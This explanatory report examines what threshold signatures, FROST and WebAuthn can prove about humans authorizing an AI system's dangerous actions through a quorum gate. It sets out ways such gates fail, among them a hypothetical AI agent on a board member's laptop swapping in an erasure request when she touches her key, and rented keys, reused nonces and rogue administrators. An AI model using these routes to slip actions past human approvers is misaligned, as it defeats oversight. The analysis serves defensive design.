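# What threshold signatures can and cannot prove about genuine human authorization

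## Keys, quorums and what it means for people to authorize an action

A threshold signature is a digital signature that requires at least m of the n pieces of a secret key. Organizations give the pieces to different people so that a large payment or another serious action needs several of them to take part. The organizations tend to treat a valid signature as proof that several people authorized the action. Some researchers and standards writers now want the same arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI), so that an AI system could take its most dangerous actions only with a signature from a group of humans. But concluding from a valid signature that people authorized an action requires several further claims about who used the keys and what those people knew, and cryptography supports only one of these claims.

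### What a digital signature is

A digital signature depends on two matching numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Schneier (2000) describes the process in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, using a signer called Alice. Her computer runs a calculation on a document and her private key, then attaches the result, which is the signature. Anyone else can check the signature by running a different calculation on the document, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the signature was made with the matching private key.

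Signing software usually works on a hash of the document, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from the file. The German Federal Chamber of Notaries' *Electronic signatures* (2022), a brochure for people about to receive a signature card, compares the hash to a fingerprint because even one extra space between two words changes it. A signature is therefore valid only for the exact file that was signed. But the hash doesn't show what the document commits the signer to, which is a problem when the signer's device displays little else.

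### Splitting the power to sign

If a single private key controls an account, anyone who obtains it can sign alone. An m-of-n rule instead requires a quorum, meaning any m of n designated signers. The simplest way to do this is to give each of the n people their own complete key and count signatures. A multisignature wallet, or multisig, is an account whose transactions need signatures from m of the n keys. Bitcoin Optech's *Threshold signature*, a reference page for Bitcoin developers, notes that such a transaction on Bitcoin must include all n public keys and m separate signatures.

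A threshold signature starts from one key held in pieces. The idea goes back to *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists and a cabinet that must open only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist needs 252 keys, because for every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can.

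Shamir's scheme shares a secret using school algebra instead of padlocks. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, just as two determine a straight line. To share a secret number D among five people so that any three can recover it, a dealer picks a random curve q(x) = D + ax + bx² and gives person number i the value q(i) as a key share. Suppose the secret is 7 and the curve is 7 + 2x + 3x². The first three people receive 12, 23 and 40. Together they can work out the curve and find its value at zero: 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two people cannot do this. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, which makes every possible secret fit the two known points equally well, so two shares reveal nothing about the third or D.

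In Shamir's design, a machine reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the company's signing key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. Many later schemes produce the signature without ever assembling the key in one place. Both approaches produce one ordinary-looking signature that anyone can check against one public key.

The compactness of a threshold signature saves transaction fees and protects privacy. But as Bitcoin Optech explains, it also means an outsider cannot tell which key holders signed, or even that the signature needed more than one. An organization that wants to know who signed has to record this separately, for instance by routing all messages between the signers through a logging server. A multisig does show which keys signed, which gives an investigator a starting point, although it doesn't identify the people who used them.

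### Why organizations do this, and why for AI

Shamir gave two reasons for splitting a key. The first is to protect against both loss and theft, since extra copies of a key make it harder to lose but easier to steal. If a key is split into five shares and any three are enough to sign, the owners can still sign after a fire destroys two shares and a thief secretly copies two of the remaining three. The thief has too few shares to sign. The second reason is to limit misuse. If every executive has the full key, any of them can write a fraudulent cheque, but requiring all of them to cooperate on every cheque would bring the company to a standstill. Requiring any three means that a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices.

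In the same paper, Shamir suggests giving the company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one. Three executives can then sign, or a vice-president with one executive, or the president alone, and the signature is the same in each case. So the m in m-of-n is the number of shares required, and the number of people needed to supply them depends on how the shares were distributed.

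For AI, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI models, most directly addresses the risk of a single insider. It calls for two authorized people to approve privileged operations, above all those on a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on the keys protecting them. The stated reason is that private companies have a limited ability to vet their staff against sophisticated adversaries. The standard also repeats older US government advice to consider rotating the approvers, since two people who always work together can collude.

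Other proposals have a quorum authorize an AI before it acts. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, has several supervisors approve each high-risk action, with either separate signatures or one threshold signature. The main expected delay is the wait for supervisors to respond, not the computation. AuthGuard-R allows advance approval of a class of low-risk actions for one mission, but ties each high-risk approval to an exact robot, mission version, scope and expiry time. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human authorized an AI agent's work, plans to add threshold signatures for "M-of-N human authorization" in its next version. HDP only records the authorization, so other software must stop an agent that exceeds it.

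Some quorums in this literature include signers that are not people. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives the example of a 2-of-3 wallet whose signers are a hardware device, a key share and a "human backup", and only the last is labelled human. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes payments that an AI assistant makes for a customer. Each payment requires the assistant's signature and a second one from either the human customer or an insurance underwriter. This rule may be sensible for insured payments, but it means that "two of three signed" can be true when the customer has done nothing.

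### From a valid signature to an authorized action

Suppose a company uses an AI system to manage its computer infrastructure, and the system can take irreversible actions, such as erasing the only copy of an archive. The company puts a gate in front of those actions, meaning software or hardware that lets an action run only if a valid quorum signature accompanies it. Each of the five board members holds one key share, and any three can together produce a valid signature. A request to erase the archive arrives with a valid signature, and the gate lets it through.

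To get from there to "three board members authorized this", all of the following have to hold:

1. The signature is valid for this exact request under the board's public key.
2. At least three of the five key shares went into making it.
3. People used those shares, rather than malicious software or a thief's script.
4. They were different people.
5. Each of them saw the action that the signature released.
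6. Each of them understood it.
7. Each judged it independently of the others.
8. Each was free to refuse.

Only the step from claim 1 to claim 2 is cryptographic. It rests on unforgeability, the proved property that nobody with fewer than three shares can make a valid signature on a new message. The claims from 3 onward are about people, machines and workplaces, and the evidence for them has to come from there. When claims 3 to 8 all hold, the approval is genuine authorization, meaning that distinct people understood the action, judged it independently and were free to refuse.

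The later claims can fail separately. Three members may read a request carefully but sign because someone has threatened them. They may be under no pressure but sign whatever the chair has already signed. Or they may approve one thing while their keys sign another, as happened in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Modest doubts also add up, so an organization can be fairly comfortable about each step and still have a weak case for the whole. If each of claims 3 to 8 had a 95% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. The 95% figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real probabilities, which will differ a lot between a careful board and a careless one.

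### The key and the person

Security engineers hope signatures will provide non-repudiation, which means that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how AI agents get permission to act, distinguishes two kinds. Key-holder non-repudiation is proof that the holder of a private key produced the signature, and the review describes it as reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that humans understood and intended the specific effect that followed. The review describes this as an open problem that more cryptography cannot solve.

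Their reason is that a person approves a general task, but a language model decides by probabilistic reasoning which concrete operations to carry out, and that reasoning leaves no cryptographic trace. They think the gap can be narrowed either by requiring human approval for consequential actions or by proving formally that the final operation lies within the original instruction. The board in the example uses human approval. Its members sign the exact erasure, so no model interprets their approval before it takes effect. This is a good reason to ask for signatures on final actions rather than on plans.

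A much older gap remains between a person and her key. *Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) points out that Alice's signature proves "only that her private key did" the signing. Malicious code on her computer can use the key without her knowledge. Even if the computer requires a fingerprint for every signature, the code can wait until she approves one document and then sign a different one.

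In an essay later that year, Schneier wrote that he had signed thousands of electronic documents but had never performed the signature calculation himself; his computer had. A judge who sees Alice's paper signature has reason to think she held the page and read it, but can't tell from a digital signature whether she ever saw the document. Schneier proposed a small trusted device with its own screen and keyboard, though he conceded that the security would then come from the device rather than the mathematics. He still thought digital signatures were useful where little money is at stake or where the parties have other grounds for trust.

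"Reliably achievable" therefore looks slightly generous for key-holder non-repudiation. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) had already distinguished technical non-repudiation, the assurance that the matching private key made the signature, from legal non-repudiation, which depends on how well anyone can establish who possessed or controlled that key. Mathematics provides the technical assurance, but the legal kind depends on practical matters such as passwords, locked drawers and whether an assistant knows the PIN. If "key holder" means the board member to whom the company assigned a share, a signature alone doesn't show that she used it.

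Intent non-repudiation would still not establish genuine authorization. A board member under threat may fully understand the erasure and intend it in order to keep herself safe. Proof of her intent would establish claims 5 and 6, but not that she decided independently or was free to refuse.

### How the law copes

Courts have to decide cases without proof of anyone's state of mind, so electronic-signature law relies on presumptions that the other side can rebut. Under Article 25 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), or eIDAS, a "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It must first meet the conditions in Article 26 for an "advanced" signature. It has to belong uniquely to the signatory, identify that person and reveal any later change to the data. The signatory must also be able to use the signing key, with a high level of confidence,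 "under his sole control". A qualified signature also needs an approved device and certificate. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), if the check of a qualified signature follows the official standards, the law presumes that the conditions, including sole control, held at the time of signing.

As the German Federal Chamber of Notaries tells its card users, a verified qualified signature is prima facie evidence in German civil procedure that the declaration is authentic. An opponent can undermine this evidence only with facts that raise serious doubts about whether the responsible person made the declaration.

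These presumptions are about who signed, but in 1995 Utah went further and presumed that the person named in the certificate intended to be bound. According to *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, critics objected that ordinary users often cannot tell whether their system is working properly and may lose control of it, and the state later replaced the statute with a less demanding one. No technical feature of a signature removes the defences that remain after someone admits the signature is theirs, which the column lists as duress, drunkenness, mental incapacity and mistake of fact.

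A board's threshold signature fits this scheme badly because Article 26 describes one signatory with sole control of one key. No board member controls the board's key alone, and the signature doesn't identify any of them. Timing is a bigger problem, because a gate acts as soon as the signature verifies, while rebuttal happens later, before a judge who can void a contract or order repayment. A board member who never saw the request might well convince a court of that a year later, but by then the archive would be gone.

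## What the signature proves: enough key shares were used on one exact message

The best-supported step in the chain is from claim 1, that the signature is valid, to claim 2, that at least three of the board's five key shares were used. But the proof of this step holds only under certain conditions, and some older proofs establish slightly less than claim 2. An example small enough to work by hand shows where the guarantee comes from.

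### Signing with two shares out of three

The example uses Schnorr signatures, which work with powers of a fixed number. Here the number is 2 and the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Since 2^11 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers repeat every eleven steps, so the exponents only matter modulo 11.

The private key is an exponent, here 7, and the public key is 2^7 mod 23 = 13. Computing the public key from the private key is easy, but the reverse requires solving the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can do that here by trying at most eleven exponents, but real systems have about 2^252 or more.

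To let any two of three holders sign, a dealer applies Shamir's method with a straight line, f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11. Holders 1, 2 and 3 receive the shares 10, 2 and 5. As before, one share alone reveals nothing about the secret, but publishing the public key, 13, ends this perfect secrecy because only one secret matches it. From then on, the secret is safe only as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

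Two holders could recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results modulo 11. The weight for holder i is the product of j/(j − i) over every other participant j, with the division also done modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 have weights 7 and 5, and 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 2 have weights 2 and 10, and 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40, which is also 7 modulo 11.

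The holders can sign without doing this sum. Someone with the whole key would make a Schnorr signature by picking a random one-time number r, called a nonce, and computing R = 2^r. The signer would then hash R, the public key and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge, and compute z = r + c × 7. The signature is the pair (R, z). The formula for z uses only addition and multiplication, so the holders can each compute a piece of z and add the pieces.

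Suppose two holders pick the nonces 4 and 9. These add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11, so R = 2^2 = 4. Suppose also that the hash gives c = 5. Each holder multiplies the challenge, her weight and her share, then adds her nonce:

| | Holders 1 and 3 | Holders 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Piece from holder 1 | 4 + 5 × 7 × 10 = 354, leaves 2 | 4 + 5 × 2 × 10 = 104, leaves 5 |
| Piece from the other holder | 9 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 134, leaves 2 | 9 + 5 × 10 × 2 = 109, leaves 10 |
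| Sum z, modulo 11 | 4 | 15, leaves 4 |

To check the signature (4, 4), anyone can recompute the challenge c and test whether 2^z equals R × 13^c. The left side is 2^4 = 16. On the right, 13^5 leaves a remainder of 4, and 4 × 4 = 16, so the signature is valid.

Both pairs get the same z because their weighted shares always add up to 7. One person with the whole key and the nonce 2 would also get the same z. This is why a threshold signature hides its signers, even from someone with unlimited computing power. The anonymity may also make the holders check less carefully, since people tend to make less effort when nobody can identify their contribution.

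The test also ties the signature to one message. If someone alters the request and the hash gives a different challenge, say 6, the right side becomes 4 × 13^6. That leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 16, so the signature fails. This example has only eleven possible challenges, so about one altered message in eleven would pass by chance. In a real scheme, the probability is negligible.

### How FROST does it

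FROST is a threshold Schnorr scheme that Komlo and Goldberg introduced in 2020. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, set out a version for implementers. The document is better known as RFC 9591, and it is an informational specification rather than a formal Internet standard. A Coordinator, which holds no secret, chooses the signers and passes data between them. Signing then works as follows:

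1. Before any signing, a dealer or a joint procedure gives each holder i a key share sᵢ. Everyone learns the group's public key and a public key for each share.
2. In the first round, each chosen holder generates two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the Coordinator the matching public values, called commitments. This can happen before the message exists, so a commitment isn't an approval.
3. In the second round, the Coordinator sends each holder the message and the full list of commitments. The holder's software checks that its own commitments are on the list and computes a signature share, zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + cλᵢsᵢ, where λᵢ is the weight and c is the challenge. It then deletes the nonces.
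4. The Coordinator adds the signature shares together and tests the result. If the test fails, it can check each signature share against that holder's public key to find the bad one.
5. Anyone can verify the finished signature exactly as if one person had made it.

The toy example leaves out the binding factor ρᵢ, a hash of the group's public key, the message, the list of commitments and the holder's number. In earlier threshold Schnorr schemes, an attacker could run many signing sessions at once, choose his own commitments after seeing the honest ones and combine the answers into a forgery. With the binding factor, changing the message or any commitment changes what every holder computes, so the attacker can no longer combine answers from different sessions.

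A holder must never use a nonce twice. Suppose holder 1 in the toy example signs a second message with holder 3, reusing the nonce 4, and the challenge changes from 5 to 6. Her piece of the signature is now 6 instead of 2. The difference, 4, must equal (6 − 5) × 7 × her share, and the only share that fits is 10. Anyone who saw both pieces can now use her share without her. Later signatures made this way would still satisfy claim 2, because her share did go into them, but she might know nothing about them.

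FROST signatures also don't record refusals. If the first signers a Coordinator chooses decline, it can try others, and a board of five has ten possible groups of three. The final signature looks the same whether the other two members were on holiday or had objected. Connolly and colleagues leave it to the application to detect when a key holder doesn't take part.

### The forgery game

Cryptographers define unforgeability through a game between an attacker and the scheme. Bellare, Crites and colleagues (2022), in *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures*, give a version that covers FROST. With m as the threshold, it runs like this:

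1. The attacker names a set C of holders to corrupt, with |C| < m, and receives their key shares. He also controls the Coordinator.
2. He may ask any honest holder for commitments, and for a signature share on any message he likes, as often as he likes.
3. He finally outputs a message M and a signature. He wins if the signature is valid for M and he did not obtain it trivially, meaning with enough help from honest holders.

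A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. It is difficult to decide how much help from honest holders makes a forgery trivial, so that it doesn't count as a win. Let S(M) be the set of honest holders who gave the attacker a signature share on M. In most earlier work, a forgery counted as trivial if S(M) contained anyone, which Bellare and colleagues call level 0. At their level 1, it is trivial only if |S(M)| ≥ m − |C|, meaning that the holders in S(M) and the corrupted holders C together reach the threshold m.

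Suppose an attacker has one board member's share and gets one honest member to sign the erasure request. The board's rule requires three shares, so he is one short. If he could still produce a valid signature, it would not count as a forgery at level 0. Establishing claim 2 in full therefore takes a proof at level 1 or higher. Bellare and colleagues point out that this matters in practice, because signers in digital wallets also check what they are signing. A signature guarantees that enough signers had the chance to inspect the message only at level 1 or higher.

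For a small board, the difference is minor. The same paper proves that any scheme secure at level 0 is also secure at level 1, though the attacker's chance of success may grow by a factor equal to the number of ways to choose m − 1 holders from n. For three of five, that factor is 10. For 50 of 100, it is about 10^29, so the level 0 proof is of little use.

Level 2 requires enough honest holders to have answered the same signing request. Suppose one board member approves the erasure on Monday but the others refuse, and on Thursday two of those others approve a new request with identical wording. A scheme that meets only level 1 could combine the three approvals, even if the first member had changed her mind by then. FROST does not allow this because it meets level 3, which is stricter than level 2.

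It fails level 4, as the following attack shows. Any three of twenty holders can sign, and the attacker has corrupted holders 5 and 10. He sends holder 11 a request that names holders 11, 15 and 20 as the signers, with commitments that he invented for 15 and 20. Holder 11's weight happens to be 25/3 both in that group and in the group of 5, 10 and 11, so her answer fits a signature made with the two corrupted holders. Three shares went into the signature, so claim 2 still holds, but holder 11 thought she was signing with two colleagues who did not know about the request. If she signed partly because she trusted them, the attacker exploited that trust.

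To fix this, each holder can sign her commitments with a separate ordinary key, so that the others can check where they came from. A board that shows its members who else is signing should require this, because otherwise the list of names may be false.

Definitions of the levels are still changing. Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao (2024), in *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes*, found that level 4 as originally written does not always imply level 3, and they strengthened it so that it does. They also built a tool that searches for attacks on larger systems that rely on a threshold scheme, including attacks that exploit the differences between levels. An organization buying a gate, which is one such system, should ask which level its signing scheme meets, since "provably unforgeable" could mean any of them.

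### What the proof assumes

The proof for FROST shows that a successful forger could be used to solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. One can run the forger until it needs the challenge for its forgery, then run it again from that point with a different challenge. This can yield two signatures with the same R. In the toy example, challenge 5 gives z = 4 and challenge 6 gives z = 0. Subtracting gives (4 − 0)/(5 − 6) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the private key. A repeated nonce is dangerous because it allows the same subtraction.

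Because the attacker can also request signature shares, Bellare and colleagues need a slightly stronger assumption than the hardness of a single discrete logarithm. It is called the one-more discrete logarithm assumption. Someone who receives a number of random discrete logarithm problems, and can have any smaller number of discrete logarithms solved on request, still can't solve all the original problems. The proof also treats the hash function as if its outputs were truly random. If ε is the chance of breaking the one-more assumption, the forger's chance of winning is at most

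4nq√(ε + 6q/p),

where n is the number of holders, p is the size of the group and q roughly counts the attacker's signing requests and hash calculations. The bound is loose. With five holders, a billion calculations and ε = 10^−30, it allows a chance of about 2 in 100,000. This reflects slack in the proof rather than any known attack, but it is a reason not to quote the theorem as if it put a tiny number on the risk for a particular board.

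The assumption about discrete logarithms looked much safer a few months ago. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) traces the warning to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, though he rejects the word "cracked". The weakness concerns elliptic curves, according to Wang (2026) in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*. Every FROST configuration in RFC 9591 uses an elliptic curve.

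It is unclear how serious the weakness is. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h infers that P-256, one of the curves in RFC 9591, is significantly weaker than engineers had assumed, but notes that no public paper explains by how much. Parekh's *AI* (2026) quotes a statement from government agencies that recent AI advances pose no immediate and widespread threat. Researchers in Bochum had already published a subexponential method for computing elliptic-curve discrete logarithms in late October, as kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. We can't tell how much computation an attack on a 256-bit curve would take just from how the method's running time grows with key size.

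Splitting a key does not protect against an attacker who can compute the discrete logarithm of the board's public key. That attacker has the whole private key and needs no shares, whether the rule is three of five or five of five. A gate that an organization expects to use for years therefore needs a secure way to switch to a different signature scheme.

The proof also assumes that the attacker corrupts fewer than m holders and chooses them before the game starts. A real attacker would more likely watch the board for a while and then target whoever seemed careless or short of money, which cryptographers call adaptive corruption. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, showed that proving FROST secure against an adaptive attacker who corrupts up to m − 1 holders requires either changing the scheme or assuming that a further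 problem is hard. Crites, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Security of FROST*, proved it secure without that extra assumption when the attacker corrupts at most (m − 1)/2 holders, or one member of a three-of-five board.

*On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, it was still unknown whether the further problem is hard. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) offers a modified scheme that does not rely on that problem.

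None of this matters much for a board of five. Bellare and colleagues note that security can be proved by guessing in advance which holders the attacker will corrupt, which weakens the bound by a factor of 2^n for n holders. That factor is only 32 for five holders, but it is so large for a network of hundreds that the open question matters a great deal there.

What the signature proves also depends on how the key was generated. If a dealer creates the shares, Connolly and colleagues require that the dealer be trusted to use good randomness, keep the secrets confidential and delete them afterwards. Holders can check that their shares are consistent. In the toy example, the dealer commits to the two numbers in the line 7 + 3x by publishing the remainders of 2^7 and 2^3, which are 13 and 8. Holder 3, whose share is 5, checks that 2^5 and 13 × 8^3 leave the same remainder, which is 9. But no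 calculation can show that the dealer deleted the secret key, 7. A dealer who kept it could sign alone at any time, and the result would look exactly like the board's signature.

Alternatively, the holders can generate the key jointly. Each holder picks a random secret and sends every other holder a share of it. Each then adds up the shares she has received. The group's private key is the sum of all the secrets, and it never exists in one place. For a board that controls irreversible actions, this seems clearly better than trusting one administrator during setup.

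### Honest signers who sign anything

In the forgery game, a holder is honest if she keeps her share secret and follows the protocol. The attacker chooses the messages, and she returns a signature share for every well-formed request without having to read them.

Suppose an attacker convinces three honest board members to sign a request by telling them it renews a software licence, when it actually erases the archive. This is not a forgery, because S(M) contains three holders, as the board's rule requires. If he had already stolen two shares, he would need to fool only one member. In general he must fool m − |C| people, and unforgeability does not guarantee that this is difficult.

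The theorem's proof allows for signers who will approve anything, so the guarantee about key shares holds even for a careless board. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that the board was careful.

Connolly and colleagues leave the checking of messages to the application. Their specification requires a holder's software to confirm that the data it receives is mathematically valid and that its own commitments are on the list, but checking what the message means "varies by application". A payment system might check only that a transaction has the right format, or it might check that the relevant stakeholders allowed and intended it. They recommend that applications validate messages so that signers do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". In cryptography, an oracle is something that answers any query, and the forgery game models an honest holder this way. The proof therefore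 doesn't require holders to be selective about what they sign, so the application has to ensure that they are.

FROST takes the whole message as its input, so a holder's device can display the full text of the request. Applications may hash a long message first to save space, but then the device may receive only the hash. A gate for consequential actions should send each holder the full request.

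### Why "this key speaks for this person" is a premise

Even a perfect proof of claim 2 is only about shares, which are numbers. To conclude anything about board members, someone has to connect each share with a person. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) develops a logic for reasoning about such connections, and it shows precisely where the connection between a share and a person comes from.

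The logic deals with principals, which include people, machines, groups and cryptographic keys. "A says s" means that a computer may proceed as though principal A had made the statement s. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that whenever A says s, we may conclude that B says s. A joint statement by two principals, written (A ∧ B) says s, holds exactly when A says s and B says s.

Suppose the board uses a multisig, and Alice's key K has signed the erasure request. The reasoning is short:

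1. K says "erase the archive", because the signature verifies.
2. K ⇒ Alice.
3. Therefore Alice says "erase the archive".

The conclusion depends on line 2, which can be supported by a certificate, a signed statement from some authority that K belongs to Alice. Under the logic's handoff rule, if A′ speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. But the rule works only if the authority already speaks for Alice, which is another premise of the same kind. A second authority could vouch for the first, but that would require assuming that the second authority speaks for Alice.

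Alice can't supply the missing link herself because, as Lampson and colleagues observe, there is no direct path from a person to a program. She can communicate with a computer only through a channel, such as a keyboard or a key, and the computer can attribute a message to her only if it already accepts that the channel speaks for her. The rules can extend a chain that begins with such a link, but they can't create that first link.

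An authority trusted to link keys to people can also impersonate them. It can certify a key of its own under Alice's name and then act as Alice. On a board, this authority could be the administrator who enrols new members and replaces lost devices. Even with no official share, the administrator could meet the threshold alone by impersonating three members.

These links also go out of date. In the logic, a conclusion lasts only as long as its shortest-lived premise, and the system that Lampson and colleagues built typically renewed delegated authority every 30 minutes. A board might check who holds each share once, when it sets up the gate, and still rely on that check three years later. The signature would still verify even if one member had left by then and another had given her device to an assistant.

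A threshold signature gives the logic even less to start from. Line 1 becomes a statement by the board's single key, and unforgeability shows only that one of ten possible groups of three shares produced it. Even with a log of which group it was, the board still needs a premise linking each share to a person. If the logic then concludes "Alice says s", Lampson and colleagues warn that the principal "may not be present and may never have seen s".

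The logic also treats A ∧ A as the same as A. So if two of the three shares speak for Alice, a signature that meets the board's threshold is a joint statement by at most two people.

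## Whether the keys were used by different people

A valid signature on the board's erasure request shows that three of the five key shares were used to make it. Claim 3 adds that people used those shares, and claim 4 adds that they were different people. A device can supply some evidence for claim 3, because it can require a touch or a fingerprint before it signs. Evidence for claim 4 has to come mainly from whoever handed out the shares, since no device can detect who is using the other devices.

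### What a touch or a fingerprint shows

The main standard for tying a signature to a human gesture is WebAuthn, the technology behind passkeys. In its latest version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a device such as a phone or a USB security key acts as an "authenticator" and holds a private key for one website or service. The service sends a random challenge, and the authenticator signs it together with a short record that includes two flags:

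- User presence means that someone interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it.
- User verification means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint.

A board could use the hash of the erasure request as the challenge, so that each member's passkey signs that request. WebAuthn authenticators make ordinary signatures, and a finished threshold signature contains no flags, so the gate would have to collect and check the members' passkey signatures as well as the threshold signature. If only the software on a member's laptop checked them before using her share, malware on the laptop could skip the check.

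The presence flag doesn't show who touched the security key, so an assistant who finds the key in a drawer can set it. User verification is stricter, but W3C cautions that it doesn't give the service a concrete identification of the user. Two verified signatures from one key indicate the same "user", but W3C counts everyone who shares an authenticator as one user. Two people may have enrolled fingerprints on the same phone, for example, or know the same PIN. If a board member tells her assistant her PIN, the assistant can give approvals that look exactly like hers. One person may also own several authenticators and appear to be several users.

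A program can set both flags with nobody present, and its signature will still verify. The W3C standard allows authenticators that run purely as software on an ordinary computer. It requires them to obtain the user's consent, but a program can ignore that requirement. Attestation guards against such programs. When a genuine security key creates a new key pair, it can sign the new public key with a key that the manufacturer installed, and the manufacturer's certificate identifies the kind of device. A gate that accepts only certain attested models excludes home-made software, unless someone has extracted a manufacturer's key or found a flaw in the device. The gate should also refuse passkeys that can synchronize between devices, which WebAuthn marks with another flag. Otherwise, a copy of a member's key may end up on an old tablet that someone else now uses.

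But attestation describes only the device. Ganesan (2026) notes in *Agent Authenticator* that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature. An AI agent on a board member's laptop could therefore use the trick Ellison and Schneier described for malicious code and submit the erasure request just as she touches the sensor to log in to her email. Both flags would be true and she would have touched the sensor, but the agent would have chosen what her touch authorized. An agent that also had her PIN and a small motor to press the button on a security key could sign the request without her.

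W3C's WebAuthn specification defines user consent as agreement to what the user is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. Its introduction describes a WebAuthn signature as "proving the presence and consent of the user". That is a fair claim about presence if the device can be trusted, but it goes too far about consent, since the device detects only the gesture.

### Separating an agent's authority from a person's approval

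Ganesan's paper proposes a version of passkeys for AI agents. Coding agents tend to use whatever passwords and access tokens are stored on a developer's computer, where other programs can find them too. In a 2025 attack known as s1ngularity, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using the AI tools installed there to search for them.

In the Agent Authenticator design, a separate program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs for the agent, which never holds a key itself. A person first uses an ordinary passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Each later signature has two flags in place of the user presence and user verification flags. "mb" means the agent is acting within its mandate, and "ha" means a human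 approved this specific action.

The second flag is backed by a signature from the approver's passkey. When an action needs approval, the program sends a summary of it to the approver's phone. The passkey signs a hash of the data describing that action, and the service checks the signature before allowing the action. Nobody can reuse the approval for a different action, or for the same action later.

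A gate that counts people should ignore mb. It can be true while every board member is asleep, because it depends on a decision that someone made when signing the mandate. The ha flag is much better evidence, and a k-of-n version could attach several such approvals to one action. But ha still depends on a passkey, so it shows only that someone or something operated the approver's passkey for this action, and an assistant who knows the PIN can do that.

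Nobody has yet built the full system, and Ganesan's security analysis is informal. It leaves out both attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine and approvers who knowingly approve harmful actions. Ganesan expects approval fatigue and says that only user studies can show whether people review the prompts carefully.

### Renting out a key

The board member could also deliberately arrange for her share to sign without her, and be paid for it. Cryptographers call a key encumbered if its holder can use it only under conditions that someone else has helped to set. The usual tool for encumbering a key is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into and that can prove to outsiders what program it is running.

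Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023), in *Complete Knowledge*, illustrate the idea with a voter called Alice. She has a TEE generate her voting key and keep it inside, under a program that signs ballots only for Bob but lets her use the key for everything else. She can then sell a briber, Mallory, an enforceable promise that if she votes at all, she will vote for Bob. Mallory never learns the key. Alice can switch the machine off, which weakens Mallory's guarantee, but a network of TEEs can help to address this.

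In *Liquefaction* (2024), Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built a wallet platform on this principle to challenge the assumption that a single person or organization controls each private key. A holder could use it to sell access to a multisig key, among other things. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), which studies organizations run by blockchain votes, comes with open-source code for an encumbered wallet. It rates the short-term danger as limited because few of these organizations are decentralized enough for the attack to work well.

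Encumbrance means that a board member's share can contribute to a signature without any person acting. For example, the TEE's program might sign any request that arrives with a payment. A member could even split her share among strangers, using the same mathematics the board uses to split its key, and the board's signature would look the same.

Kelkar and colleagues propose a countermeasure, a proof of complete knowledge. An ordinary proof of knowledge shows only that a system as a whole can use a key, and that system might be Alice plus a TEE that restricts her. The new proof also forces the key out into the open on the prover's side, while keeping it from the person who checks the proof. They give two ways to do this:

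- A special TEE program takes in the key, makes it available to the user and attests that it has done so. This assumes that nobody can practically run one TEE inside another.
- The prover solves a puzzle within a time limit that only a Bitcoin-mining chip can meet. These chips accept only unencrypted input, and solving the puzzle means giving the chip many answers to different challenges for the same one-time number. As with a reused nonce, two such answers reveal the key to anyone watching the chip's input.

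The second method needs specialized hardware. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) requires the prover to compute the hashes one after another, so that far fewer hashes give meaningful protection. That could let people make the proofs on standard computers.

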